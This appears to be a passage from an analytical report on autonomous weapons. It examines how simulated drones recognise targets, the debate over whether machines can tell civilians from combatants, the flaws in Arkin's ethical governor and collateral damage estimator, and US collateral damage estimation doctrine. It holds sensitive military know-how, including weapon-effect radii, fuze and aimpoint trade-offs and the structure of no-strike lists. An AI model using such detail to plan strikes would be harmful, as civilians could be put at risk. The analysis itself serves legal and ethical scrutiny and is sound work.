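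When the drone works from rendered images, the test includes recognition. The simulator draws the scene as a camera would see it, and the drone's software has to find and label the objects. Because the simulator records what each object is, testers can measure every mistake exactly. They can also change one condition at a time, such as by replaying the same flight in fog. However, a drone that recognises simulated trucks may still fail on real ones, which have mud, damage and improvised covers that the artists left out.

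A simulator's designers must decide what fighters and civilians look like. If every fighter wears a uniform and no civilian does, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising uniforms, and the test will not measure whether it can identify fighters in ordinary clothes.

Testers learn the most when they use all the options on the same scenes. If a governor approved no unlawful strikes with perfect labels but approved 12 with rendered images, those 12 would come from errors in perception. Diller and colleagues designed their system to allow this kind of comparison, and its logs help testers separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning.

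### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Recognition software learns from examples, so its accuracy depends on how closely a new scene resembles them. Snow can hide the edges of a vehicle, a net can break up its outline, and a thermal camera produces quite different images from an ordinary one. A drop in accuracy is more dangerous because λ does not always fall with it. A classifier that can choose only between "military truck" and "civilian truck" must give one of those labels to a fire engine, even if its training examples included none. It may choose "military truck" with enough confidence to pass the governor's threshold.

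Diller and colleagues built changes of this kind into their tests. In their example of recognising vehicles from a drone, difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, which ranges from 500 to 6,000 metres. They rate each factor from 10 to 100. The drone passes if it detects a vehicle with a confidence of at least 0.35 in at least half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is in view. They call this one-half pass mark τ, the same symbol Arkin uses for his threshold for permitting an attack, but the two are unrelated.

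This pass mark suits a search for vehicles better than a decision to fire, because a confidence of 0.35 is far too low to justify an attack. The criterion also counts only frames that contain a vehicle, so a detector that reported vehicles everywhere would pass. Others of the full system's 135 measures assess whether the drone can classify bystanders and enemies. For a weapon used where civilian and military vehicles are mixed, the most important of these would be how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

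The overall difficulty rating is the lowest of the ratings for the separate factors. In one of Diller and colleagues' examples, light rain has a rating of 20, so the whole flight gets 20 even though the fog is slightly worse. This is a cautious way to give credit, because a drone that succeeds in the thickest fog but without rain gets only the lowest rating. But flights with the same rating can be very different for a camera, so an average score at each rating would not show how quickly recognition gets worse as fog thickens.

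For their own demonstration, Diller and colleagues created 215 versions of a scene in which a small drone searches for military equipment such as a mobile radar. They varied the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone classified people and vehicles well across these versions, but it often failed to hold back near bystanders. The listed settings do not include weather or sensor type, so the classification results cannot be extended to fog or a thermal camera.

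Before acting on a target, the drone had to capture the object from several viewpoints and give it the same label in consecutive frames, even if its confidence in a single image was high. Different viewpoints can correct a mistake caused by one bad angle. Agreement between consecutive frames is weaker evidence, because frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical and will usually produce the same mistake.

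### Recognising an object and judging its legal status

Whether a target is lawful often depends on facts that are not visible, although better cameras and classifiers would make labels more accurate. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, explains that sensors detect "proxy indicators" of people, such as outlines, features and gestures. Whether a person may lawfully be targeted depends instead on their role and conduct: whether they belong to a state's armed forces, have a continuous combat function in an organised armed group, or are taking a direct part in the fighting.

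A uniform is a good proxy for membership of an army, but the other groups have no similar sign. In a background paper on direct participation, the ICRC (2006) described people who act as "farmers by day and fighters by night". A photograph of such a man in his field would look the same as one of a neighbour who has never fought. According to the paper, this confusion makes civilians more likely to be attacked by mistake and leaves soldiers unable to tell who is about to attack them.

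Even a clear view of what someone is doing may not show whether they are directly participating in hostilities. A man digging beside a road at night could be planting a bomb or clearing a drain. Lawyers also dispute what counts as direct participation. The ICRC consulted experts for several years before publishing guidance, which it states expresses only its own views. To train a classifier to recognise direct participation, engineers would need people to label thousands of examples, and those people would have to choose between competing interpretations of the law. The classifier's confidence scores would then estimate how likely someone's actions are to count as direct participation under the labellers' interpretation.

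In a case about a sniper in Sarajevo, the Bosnian Serb commander Dragomir Milošević argued in his defence that soldiers on his side could have mistaken the victims for enemy troops. The Case Matrix Network lists the facts that the trial judges weighed against this. The victims were young boys in civilian clothes, the weather was good, and the sniper was close enough to see whether they were carrying weapons. There was also no military activity in the area that day, and enemy soldiers did not use the passageway where the shooting took place. A camera could help with the clothing, the distance and the weapons, but the last two facts require knowledge of the neighbourhood and of what had happened there earlier.

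Surrender and injury pose a different difficulty because a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier with raised hands is usually easy to recognise from the ground in daylight, but a thermal camera directly overhead at night may show only a warm shape that has stopped moving. A man lying on the ground may be wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle.

People inside buildings may not appear in the sensor data. A drone's cameras cannot see through a roof, so the perception system may correctly label a building as "house" with λ = 0.99 without detecting the family in the basement. The certainty value applies only to the label. To estimate the number of people inside, the weapon would need other evidence, such as records of who lives there or hours spent observing people go in and out.

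### Can machines recognise civilians?

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, considers the problem serious enough to justify a ban on autonomous targeting by robots that move freely. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argues that robots lack three things they would need to comply with the principle of distinction: adequate sensing, a definition of a civilian that a programmer can turn into code, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield.

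Sharkey wrote that cameras, lasers and infrared detectors might establish that something is a human but "could not tell us much else". He noted that face recognition worked on still pictures in the laboratory, but British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. This is now the most dated part of his case, because he wrote before neural networks transformed image recognition. He thought that even limited discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years. Software can now distinguish many kinds of people and vehicles in good conditions, as the drone in Diller and colleagues' simulation did.

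His point about definitions now applies partly to training data. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian negatively, as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer few criteria to encode. Classifiers that learn from examples do not need a written definition, but they do need people to label the examples correctly, and those people face the same disputes about direct participation. Such classifiers also make the system harder to inspect. If a neural network identifies combatants, an operator can read the governor's rule about them but cannot see how the software decided that someone was one.

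Sharkey also thought that human-level discrimination, with adequate common sense, might be beyond what computers can calculate, though he accepted that a breakthrough could change his mind. AI has since improved much faster than he expected, which weakens this prediction. But even a system that reasons very well cannot recover facts that no sensor or report has supplied. It may infer that a building is probably a home and that people are probably asleep there at 3 a.m., but be unable to determine whether there are two people inside or twenty.

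One of Sharkey's examples is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for radar signals, compares them with a database and dives on any radar that is not friendly. It cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or stands on the roof of a school, and Sharkey argues that it therefore does not satisfy distinction. However, an enemy's military radar would usually be a lawful target even on a school roof. The example instead shows that the Harpy may identify its target correctly and still have no information about the children underneath, whom the attacker must consider under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

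Sharkey also criticizes the governor itself, calling it a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems, which someone else has yet to develop. He writes that it cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Arkin's own account of his assumptions supports this. But Sharkey goes too far when he adds that the design has no inference engine. The 2009 prototype had a logic interpreter, although it could not establish whether the assertions it received were true.

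Gordon Briggs, a researcher at Tufts University, reaches a similar conclusion in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*. He observes that systems such as Arkin's assume the answers to questions like whether a soldier is surrendering. In his much simpler example, a robot's only ethical rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The operator orders it to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else, and the robot refuses. When the operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, the robot accepts this and knocks the tower down.

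Briggs improves the robot so that it relies on its own sensors, and the operator then claims that the owner has given the tower away. If the robot rejects its operator's claims after any unethical order, it becomes useless to honest people who make a mistake. In each version, the robot follows its rule but reaches the wrong result because it has accepted a false statement. Arkin's governor has a similar risk because it accepts outside intelligence. An informant with a grudge could report that a rival's house is a bomb factory, and no camera outside the house could confirm or refute this.

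In a 2012 chapter, the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello examined the difficulty of moving robots from battlefields without civilians to places where civilians live. According to Briggs, they argued that a robot in a peacekeeping or counter-insurgency mission would have to analyse people's intentions to tell combatants from noncombatants. In a tank battle in an empty desert, equipment and position are usually enough to identify a target. In a town where shopkeepers carry rifles for protection, a guard and an attacker may look identical until one of them fires. A soldier would consider whether a person seems frightened, is waiting for someone or is watching a patrol, and a machine would need a comparable way to infer what people believe and want.

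Arkin generally answers that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also make these mistakes. He argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually identify targets better than soldiers do. Robots do not have to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when identification is uncertain. They could combine information from many sensors, including radar that works through walls, much faster than a person could. They also need not be affected by fear, anger or "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs. Arkin says this tendency probably played a part when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

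He supports the comparison with a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These figures show that human restraint is unreliable, but they do not measure how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter. To measure that and compare it with machines, researchers would have to show both the same scenes and count the errors of each.

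The advantage of holding fire also depends on λ. A robot that does not fear for its life can wait when its certainty is low, whereas a frightened soldier may not. But the classifier in the town square had high certainty and was still wrong about most of the people it flagged, so a robot using it would have attacked them anyway. A robot without emotions may also be prone to scenario fulfilment. If an intelligence report leads the software to rate it as very likely that a house is full of fighters, the software may label the next person who comes out as a combatant on very little further evidence.

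Arkin lists software that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining" and says it is too early to know whether the project will succeed. He and Sharkey therefore disagree mostly about the software's prospects and what to do in the meantime. Arkin wants to continue the research because better identification could save civilian lives, while Sharkey wants a ban because nobody can rely on that improvement.

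Sparrow's *Robots and respect* takes a position between them. It reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics and finds the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings stronger than the critics allow. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, describes distinction as a demand on combatants, which supports a similar view. If commanders can establish that an area of open sea contains only warships, they have done much of the distinguishing before they launch the weapon, so it needs far less ability to recognise civilians. In the convoy scene, the weapon has to do this itself because there is a hospital, apartments and a taxi.

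## How the governor limits collateral damage

The collateral damage estimator runs the last of the governor's four checks, searching for a weapon and release point that keep expected harm acceptable.

### The search for a weapon and a release point

The estimator starts from the target, its surroundings and its necessity score. This score is a number from 1 to 5 by which the prototype ranks a target's military importance, and it is not the legal concept of military necessity. The search then runs as follows:

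1. Select the weapon that is most effective against this kind of target.
2. List the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target.
3. Discard any position that would break a prohibition, such as one from which the blast would damage a hospital.
4. Calculate the predicted harm for each remaining position and keep the position with the lowest.
5. If that harm is acceptable for the target's necessity score, stop and return the weapon and position. Otherwise, move to a less effective weapon and go back to step 2.

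The governor blocks the attack if every combination of weapon and position would break a prohibition. It also blocks the attack if every combination that breaks no prohibition would do too much harm for a target of that importance. If the search finds an acceptable combination, the governor permits the attack, but only with that weapon and from that position.

Arkin and colleagues call the predicted harm "carnage", a total that combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, friendly forces and the enemy. In law, the deaths of enemy soldiers do not count as incidental harm, so including them could make a strike look worse because it killed more enemy soldiers.

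The pseudocode also doesn't specify how many damaged buildings equal one death, and the answer can change which position the governor selects. Suppose one position would wreck an empty school and hurt nobody, while another would spare the school and kill a passer-by. The first does less harm only if a school counts for less than a life. Human planners face the same problem. Chatham House (2018) explains that an attacker must give each kind of incidental harm a value or weight before balancing it against the military advantage. It also covers more kinds of harm than the prototype does, including disease, damage to the natural environment and, in principle, mental harm.

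Step 5 contains a small error. Read literally, the pseudocode tests the harm from the last position examined instead of the best one. The best position can never be more harmful than the last, so this error could make the governor reject a usable weapon but not accept an excessive strike.

### The damage radii and the necessity table

The designers gave each weapon a set of invented characteristics. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, they used these:

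| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Combatant radius | Civilian radius | Structural radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| 500-pound bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Each radius defines a circle around the point of impact. The estimator uses these circles to calculate whether the weapon would neutralise the target, which civilians would become casualties and which buildings it would damage. The civilian radius is always twice the combatant radius. A blast affects both groups alike, so the difference provides a safety margin by counting civilians as likely casualties at up to twice the distance at which a soldier is counted as neutralised.

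A second table sets how much harm each necessity score permits:

| Necessity score | No harm | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

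Arkin and colleagues describe these values as purely hypothetical. Scores 3 and 4 permit the same harm. At score 5 there is no limit, and only a prohibition can stop the attack. These values don't settle whether any such table could capture the legal rule on proportionality.

The table does not give casualty numbers for "low", "medium" and "high". In another of the group's simulations, a strike killed two civilians and badly damaged a civilian building, and Arkin and colleagues classed both the casualties and the structural damage as low. If the convoy scene used the same scale, the governor could accept two civilian deaths to destroy a target with a score of only 2.

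### The convoy scenario

The estimator starts with the bomb, the most effective weapon on board. It discards the release positions that break the hospital rule. It also rejects other positions from which the bomb would structurally damage the apartment building. No prohibition covers apartments, but damaging them would cause more harm than the convoy's importance justifies.

The search eventually finds a position from which the bomb would damage neither building. No position would reduce the expected civilian casualties to zero, and the bomb may still kill the people in the taxi. The estimator rates this as low harm, and the governor permits the attack.

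The hospital would be safe from the bomb regardless of the convoy's military value, but the apartments are safe only because that value is low. If the convoy were carrying an enemy commander with a necessity score of 5, the table would permit the bomb even if dropping it from any available position would destroy the apartments.

When Arkin and colleagues set up the mission, they call the military necessity of attacking small groups like the convoy relatively low and score it 2. When they work through the attack, they call it moderate, which suggests a score of 3. The result is the same here because the best position for the bomb causes low harm, which both scores permit. If that position had caused medium harm, the governor would have dropped the bomb at a score of 3 but gone on to evaluate the missiles at a score of 2.

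### Why the search can miss a less harmful attack

The estimator stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it accepted the bomb without testing the missiles. By the prototype's figures, a missile endangers civilians only within 20 feet of the impact, so it would not have endangered the people in the taxi unless they had parked almost alongside the convoy.

The designers could answer that a missile has only a 20 percent chance of neutralising the convoy, against 90 percent for the bomb. But the aircraft could fire all four of its missiles. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), a mathematical paper on assigning weapons to targets, multiplies the chances that each independent weapon will miss. With the invented figures used here, this method gives the four missiles a 59 percent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴). That is still well below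 90 percent, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an attacker should accept the lower chance of success to spare a taxi.

The fault is clearer when the weapons are almost equally effective. Suppose that planners define low harm as one or two civilian deaths and medium harm as three to ten, and that the aircraft carries two kinds of bomb:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the target | Lowest predicted civilian deaths |
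|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 90% | 4 |
| Small bomb | 88% | 0 |

If the target's importance score is 3, the estimator tests the large bomb first, finds that four civilian deaths are within the limit, and stops. If the score is 2, it rejects the large bomb, tests the small one and finds an attack that kills no civilians. Raising the score from 2 to 3 therefore adds four civilian deaths and increases effectiveness by two percentage points.

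Let H(w) be the lowest harm that weapon w can achieve from any position that breaks no prohibition, and let L(n) be the most harm permitted at necessity score n. The prototype goes through the weapons in order of effectiveness and takes the first for which H(w) ≤ L(n). To minimise harm, it would have to find the lowest H(w) among all the weapons that are effective enough, then check it against L(n). With three or four weapons on board, this would take little extra computation, but deciding what counts as effective enough would be harder.

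The duty of precautions in article 57 covers this choice of weapon even when the harm would not be excessive. Jean-François Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC, rejects a narrower reading under which attackers would only have to bomb accurately in densely populated areas. He argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that the rules on precautions are binding standards, not just encouragement to good practice. An attacker who used the large bomb in the example would probably breach article 57 unless there was a good reason not to use the small one.

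The order of the two legal steps also matters. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes an attacker who first considers precautions, such as a weapon with less blast effect, and then judges whether the remaining harm is proportionate. The prototype uses the limit on acceptable harm to decide when to stop looking for precautions, so a generous limit makes it consider fewer of them.

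Arkin and colleagues had in mind a stricter standard, Walzer's principle of double intention. The traditional principle of double effect may excuse an attacker for killing civilians if the deaths were not intended. Walzer considered this too weak and proposed that attackers must also actively try to reduce civilian deaths and accept some sacrifice to do so. The prototype follows this principle when it compares positions for one weapon, but not when it chooses between weapons.

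In the more recent *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues treat double intention as an ethical standard "above and beyond the legal requirement", though part of it is already law under article 57.

The designers wanted the estimator to maximise the chance of destroying the target and minimise collateral damage, but a single attack often cannot do both. Dennis and Fisher observe that ethical reasoning by machines nearly always involves several objectives, so methods that maximise one value do not suit it well. Some techniques optimise several objectives at once, but Dennis and Fisher warn that these tend to make a system harder to inspect and verify. An operator can at least follow the prototype's fixed order easily.

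Choosing the least harmful weapon for each shot can lead to more civilian deaths overall. Suppose a missile kills 0.5 civilians per shot on average and succeeds 20 percent of the time, while a bomb kills 2 on average and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the aircraft keeps attacking until it succeeds, missiles will kill 2.5 civilians on average (0.5 ÷ 0.2) and bombs about 2.2 (2 ÷ 0.9). An estimator that counted only the deaths expected from the next shot would select the missile.

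The pseudocode also varies the weapon and position but not the time of attack. If the taxi is waiting for a passenger and will drive off in two minutes, waiting may do the least harm, but the governor cannot postpone an attack. It also cannot propose a different target, although the United Nations' text of article 57 requires attackers to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several would give a similar advantage.

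### Which radius applies to the apartment block

The prototype's bomb damages buildings within 500 feet and harms civilians within 2,000 feet. The people in the apartments are civilians inside a building, so either radius might apply to them.

Suppose the block is 800 feet north of the convoy and has 300 residents. The bomb has a combatant radius of 1,000 feet, so it can land up to that far from the convoy and still count as neutralising it. If the aircraft aims 100 feet south of the vehicles, the block will be 900 feet from the impact, far outside the structural radius but well inside the civilian radius. The estimator therefore predicts no casualties among the residents if they are safe as long as their building is undamaged, but counts all 300 as casualties if the civilian radius applies.

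Aiming further south would not solve the problem. Even with the impact at the limit of 1,000 feet from the convoy, the block would be 1,800 feet from the impact and still inside the civilian radius. The estimator can keep a building outside that circle only if the building is at least 1,000 feet from the convoy. With the block at 800 feet, the governor would permit the bomb under one reading, but under the other it would reject the bomb at any score below 5 and turn to the missiles.

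The published account does not make clear which reading is right. In the convoy scene, Arkin and colleagues require that the area of structural damage not include the apartments, and they list only the people in the taxi as possible deaths. This suggests that walls protect the residents. But they also define the civilian radius as the area in which civilian casualties occur, with no exception for people indoors. Both statements would be true if the apartments were more than 2,000 feet from the impact, but the account gives no distances.

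The choice of radius would matter in almost any town. At a density of 10,000 people per square mile, a circle with a radius of 2,000 feet, which covers about 0.45 square miles, would contain about 4,500 people. The 500-foot circle would contain about 280. If the estimator applied the larger circle to everyone, it would almost never permit the bomb in a mixed scene. Applying the smaller one to everyone would ignore unprotected people in the street between 500 and 2,000 feet away.

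The prototype counts any pedestrian within 2,000 feet of the impact as a casualty and treats anyone walking farther away as safe. A better estimator would reduce the risk gradually with distance and treat people indoors and outdoors separately.

### What the estimate needs to know

Quéguiner points out that attackers must gather information about a target's immediate surroundings as well as the target itself, because otherwise they cannot apply the proportionality rule. He considers this hardest for emerging targets, which appear suddenly and leave no time for a full study. The convoy is an emerging target because the aircraft finds it during a patrol.

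The estimate depends first on how many people are present. If the records show that a house beside the convoy is empty when a family of five is living there, the estimator will predict no deaths and the governor will permit a bomb that kills five people. Under the casualty limits from the earlier example, five deaths would be medium harm, so the governor should have rejected the bomb at score 2. If the records show 300 people in a block that everyone left last week, the governor may block a lawful attack. Arkin and colleagues seem to have recognised this uncertainty. Their 2009 scene had a heavily populated apartment building, but when they reused the scene as a test case, they described the building as only "potentially heavily populated".

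Just Security suggests ways to reduce such errors. An attacker can send a drone in advance to watch for civilians around the target, and a second drone can look for people passing through at the moment of the attack. The prototype's aircraft works alone and would depend on its own sensors and whatever intelligence it received.

Buildings also differ in strength, but the prototype uses one structural radius for all of them. A concrete hospital and a mud-brick house would both count as damaged at 450 feet from the impact and as safe at 600 feet. Yet a block weakened by earlier strikes might collapse at 600 feet. If the estimator treats people in undamaged buildings as safe, it would predict no casualties there, and an error about one wall could kill hundreds of people. The opposite error does less harm. If the hospital is strong enough to survive at 450 feet, the governor loses a possible release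 point.

People also move after the aircraft releases its weapon. If a bomb takes 30 seconds to fall, a bus travelling at 30 miles an hour can cover a quarter of a mile before impact. It could be outside every circle when the estimator does its calculation and next to the convoy when the bomb lands. The duty to call off an unlawful attack is little help because the governor acts before release and cannot recall a falling bomb, so the estimator would have to predict where the traffic will be.

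All three circles are drawn as if the weapon lands where the aircraft aimed it. Ove Dullum, a scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, believes that imprecise delivery may be the main source of collateral damage from explosive weapons. As an example, Dullum (2022) imagines an inexperienced unit that fires heavy mortars with sloppy aim at industrial buildings next to homes and a school. A position 510 feet from a hospital passes the governor's prohibition check, but a miss of 10 feet towards the hospital is enough to damage it. The estimator could add the likely miss distance to each radius, but this would rule out more positions.

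The search will tend to underestimate the harm of the attack it chooses, even if the estimator's errors are as often too high as too low. Suppose that ten release positions would each kill three civilians, and that the estimator is equally likely to predict two or four deaths for each, independently of the others. If the limit is two deaths, any single position has a 50 percent chance of passing. But the search picks the lowest of the ten predictions, and there is a 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that the estimator predicts two deaths for at least one position. The governor would nearly always permit an attack that it should block. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse. It gets worse as the estimator considers more positions, so a more thorough search also requires more accurate predictions. In this example, a second estimate from fresh data for the chosen position would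 catch about half of these mistakes.

Engineers would have to compare predictions with actual damage to measure such errors. Analysts cited by Defense Daily say nobody has calibrated even the US military's formal estimates this way.

### What happens after a wrong estimate

The ethical adaptor compares observed harm with predicted harm to set its guilt value, but does not use the result to improve the estimator. The guilt value rises when dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ, where dᵢ is the observed harm of type i, d̂ᵢ is the predicted harm and tᵢ is a set threshold. For civilian casualties the threshold can be zero, so one unexpected casualty is enough to raise the value.

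Arkin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated helicopter drone. It dropped a bomb after predicting no harm to civilians or buildings, but the bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. The adaptor added 57.75 points of guilt out of a maximum of 100:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The first term covers the two deaths, at one point each. The second adds 50 points because the casualties were one category worse than predicted, and the third adds 25 because the structural damage was too. The aircraft lost the use of its bombs. It then attacked a second target with a missile, again caused more civilian casualties than predicted, and lost the use of all its weapons. The designers describe the numbers as arbitrary placeholders.

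In this calculation, the two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and prediction errors account for the rest. The factor of 0.75 reflects the mission's importance and falls to 0.5 for the most important missions. The same mistake then has less effect on the aircraft's weapons, although a faulty estimate is just as likely to be wrong again. The adaptor also leaves the damage radii unchanged, so the estimator would repeat its mistake with any weapon still available.

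A strike that kills two civilians when the estimator predicted two adds no guilt, because it does not exceed the prediction. Ten such strikes would kill twenty people, yet each would pass the governor's test and none would trigger the adaptor. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a mathematical framework for dependable machines, notes that governors assess individual actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine has departed from acceptable behaviour.

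### One number or a range of outcomes

The estimator gives a single figure for the harm from each release position, but two attacks with the same average harm can carry very different risks. For example, one position might be certain to kill the two people in the taxi, while another would spare the taxi but have a 1 percent chance of collapsing the apartment building and killing 200 people.

| | First position | Second position |
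|---|---|---|
| Average number of deaths | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 people die | 0% | 1% |

An estimator that compared averages would treat the two positions as equal. The pseudocode replaces its current choice only when it finds a strictly lower figure, so it would keep whichever position it tested first.

With a probability distribution, planners could also limit the chance of a disaster. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* uses a similar method for a different purpose. Because a good average result can hide a failure to hit the most important targets, it requires the chance of missing target i to be no more than a small number, εᵢ. For civilian harm, the equivalent would be P(H > h) ≤ ε, where H is the number of deaths. If h is 20 and ε is 0.1 percent, this rule excludes the second position.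 In *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, the legal scholar McNeal writes that the US process also has an aim stated as a probability, which is that the chance of serious or lethal wounds to noncombatants should stay below 10 percent.

Someone would still have to choose h and ε, and the second position is not obviously worse. It would very probably kill nobody, whereas the first would kill two people. Averages do not settle the legal question either. Chatham House interprets "expected" harm as harm that was reasonably foreseeable, and lawyers could disagree about whether a 1 percent chance of collapse qualifies. Fixing ε would also mean treating the certainty an attacker needs as a particular threshold. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, identify this tendency in abstract discussions of targeting.

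An average death toll can differ widely from the tolls of individual strikes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models make military decisions, calculated a typical death toll for each kind of civilian target as the mean of three of the deadliest recorded events from 2015 to 2024. The three hospital events had reported tolls of 60, 100 and 471, for a mean of 210. The school events had tolls of 77, 82 and 100, for a mean of 86. The school mean is close to all three tolls, while the hospital mean is more than twice two of the tolls and less than half the third. The events were chosen because they were extreme, so they do not show what a typical strike would do.

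A distribution can also show when the aircraft should look again before it attacks. If the apartments are equally likely to hold 300 people or none, the average is 150, which is wrong in either case. The two possibilities call for opposite decisions, and an hour of watching the doors and windows might show which is true. The prototype is designed to seek more information when it is unsure what a target is, but its estimator has no similar measure of uncertainty about who is nearby.

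*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) reports a simulation in which people and software together weighed military advantage against collateral damage. The balance was lawful at first, but when uncertainty about the environment was high, military advantage fell below zero while collateral damage stayed elevated. The researchers recommend adding a stochastic collateral-damage estimator, which treats harm as a matter of chance, so that commanders could test whether an attack would remain proportionate across a wider range of conditions.

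## How armed forces estimate collateral damage, and why civilians are still killed

Arkin's prototype used invented weapon data, but the US military estimates collateral damage with figures from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method in a 2015 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, which the Pentagon first restricted to official use and later released. A 2021 edition may have changed some details.

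Trained analysts apply the method to bombs, missiles and artillery, and give the result to the commander who decides on the strike. The commander may conclude that other factors, such as the mission or the risk to friendly troops, outweigh the estimate. The Joint Chiefs also say that nobody should treat the estimate as the only reason to delay fire on a lawful target. In Arkin's design, by contrast, a high estimate is enough to block an attack.

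### The no-strike list

A no-strike list is a database of protected sites, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack unless a site's status changes. Each regional command keeps lists for the countries in its area. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supervises the entries, which are stored in a national intelligence database called the Modernized Integrated Database.

The list has two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, cemeteries, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, banks and power stations. In the convoy scene, the hospital would be in Category I and the apartment building in Category II. The taxi would be in neither, because the categories cover only facilities.

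Forces may attack a military target next to a listed site, but analysts must estimate the damage to the site. The same applies to a school or clinic inside a military base. Analysts must outline the school or clinic separately from the base and, unless they have confirmed otherwise, assume that civilians use it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require coordinates for protected sites to be as accurate as those for targets. Suppose a weapon is dangerous within 100 metres, and the database places a clinic 120 metres from the target. If the clinic is actually 60 metres away, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the clinic is safe. Staff must also check the database for duplicate records, mismatched names and wrong category codes.

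Images used for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend this limit to 180 days if there is no sign of change. The limit does not set a schedule for updating the intelligence database, so an analyst could have a recent photograph of a building but a record of its use that is several years old.

When a site loses its protection, staff keep the original record and add a second one with the site's new function. They must then send the change to every unit that uses the list. The Joint Chiefs warn that delays in doing so increase the risk of unintended harm.

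### Five questions and five levels

Planners must answer five questions before any strike:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
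5. Would the harm be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and does a higher command need to decide?

In this sequence, planners look for a less harmful attack before they ask how much harm is acceptable, whereas the prototype stops searching once it finds an acceptable weapon.

Analysts work through up to five levels of estimation. At each of the first four, they draw a circle around the target, or a band around its outline, and look for civilians and civilian objects inside. The width of this zone is called the collateral effects radius. If the zone is empty, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. If not, the estimate is "high" and they go on to the next level, which usually has a smaller radius but places more restrictions on the attack.

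| Level | Weapon that analysts consider | Main restriction if the estimate is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | None |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | That weapon and fuze setting |
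| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier, with a casualty estimate | Sometimes a limit on the time of attack |

Some targets go to level 5 regardless of what is nearby, including dual-use sites such as a power station that supplies both an army and a city.

The radius includes the distance by which the weapon may miss, which the prototype ignores. Analysts combine two errors:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

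The delivery error is the radius around the aimpoint within which 90 percent of weapons should land. The target location error is the radius within which the target's true position should lie 90 percent of the time. If these errors are 6 and 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres, and analysts add that to the radius of the weapon's effects.

At levels 1 to 3, the radius marks the distance beyond which someone standing unprotected in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 instead uses a threshold of less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings. It assumes civilians are indoors and that the main danger to them is a collapsing building. Analysts still have to count people outdoors, using the level 3 radius. The method therefore distinguishes between indoor and outdoor civilians, a distinction that Arkin and colleagues left unclear. But the Joint Chiefs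 acknowledge that nobody has worked out the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although troops have seen that it is a significant danger.

Planners have several ways to reduce the harm. A delayed fuze lets a bomb bury itself before it explodes, which stops most fragments but throws earth and stones out of the crater. A fuze that detonates the bomb in the air does less damage to buildings but puts people outside in more danger. Most fragments fly forward, so a pilot can choose an approach that sends them away from a hospital. Planners can also move the aimpoint or take account of walls that shield civilians. All these choices can make the attack less effective, and a restricted approach may expose the aircraft to enemy fire.

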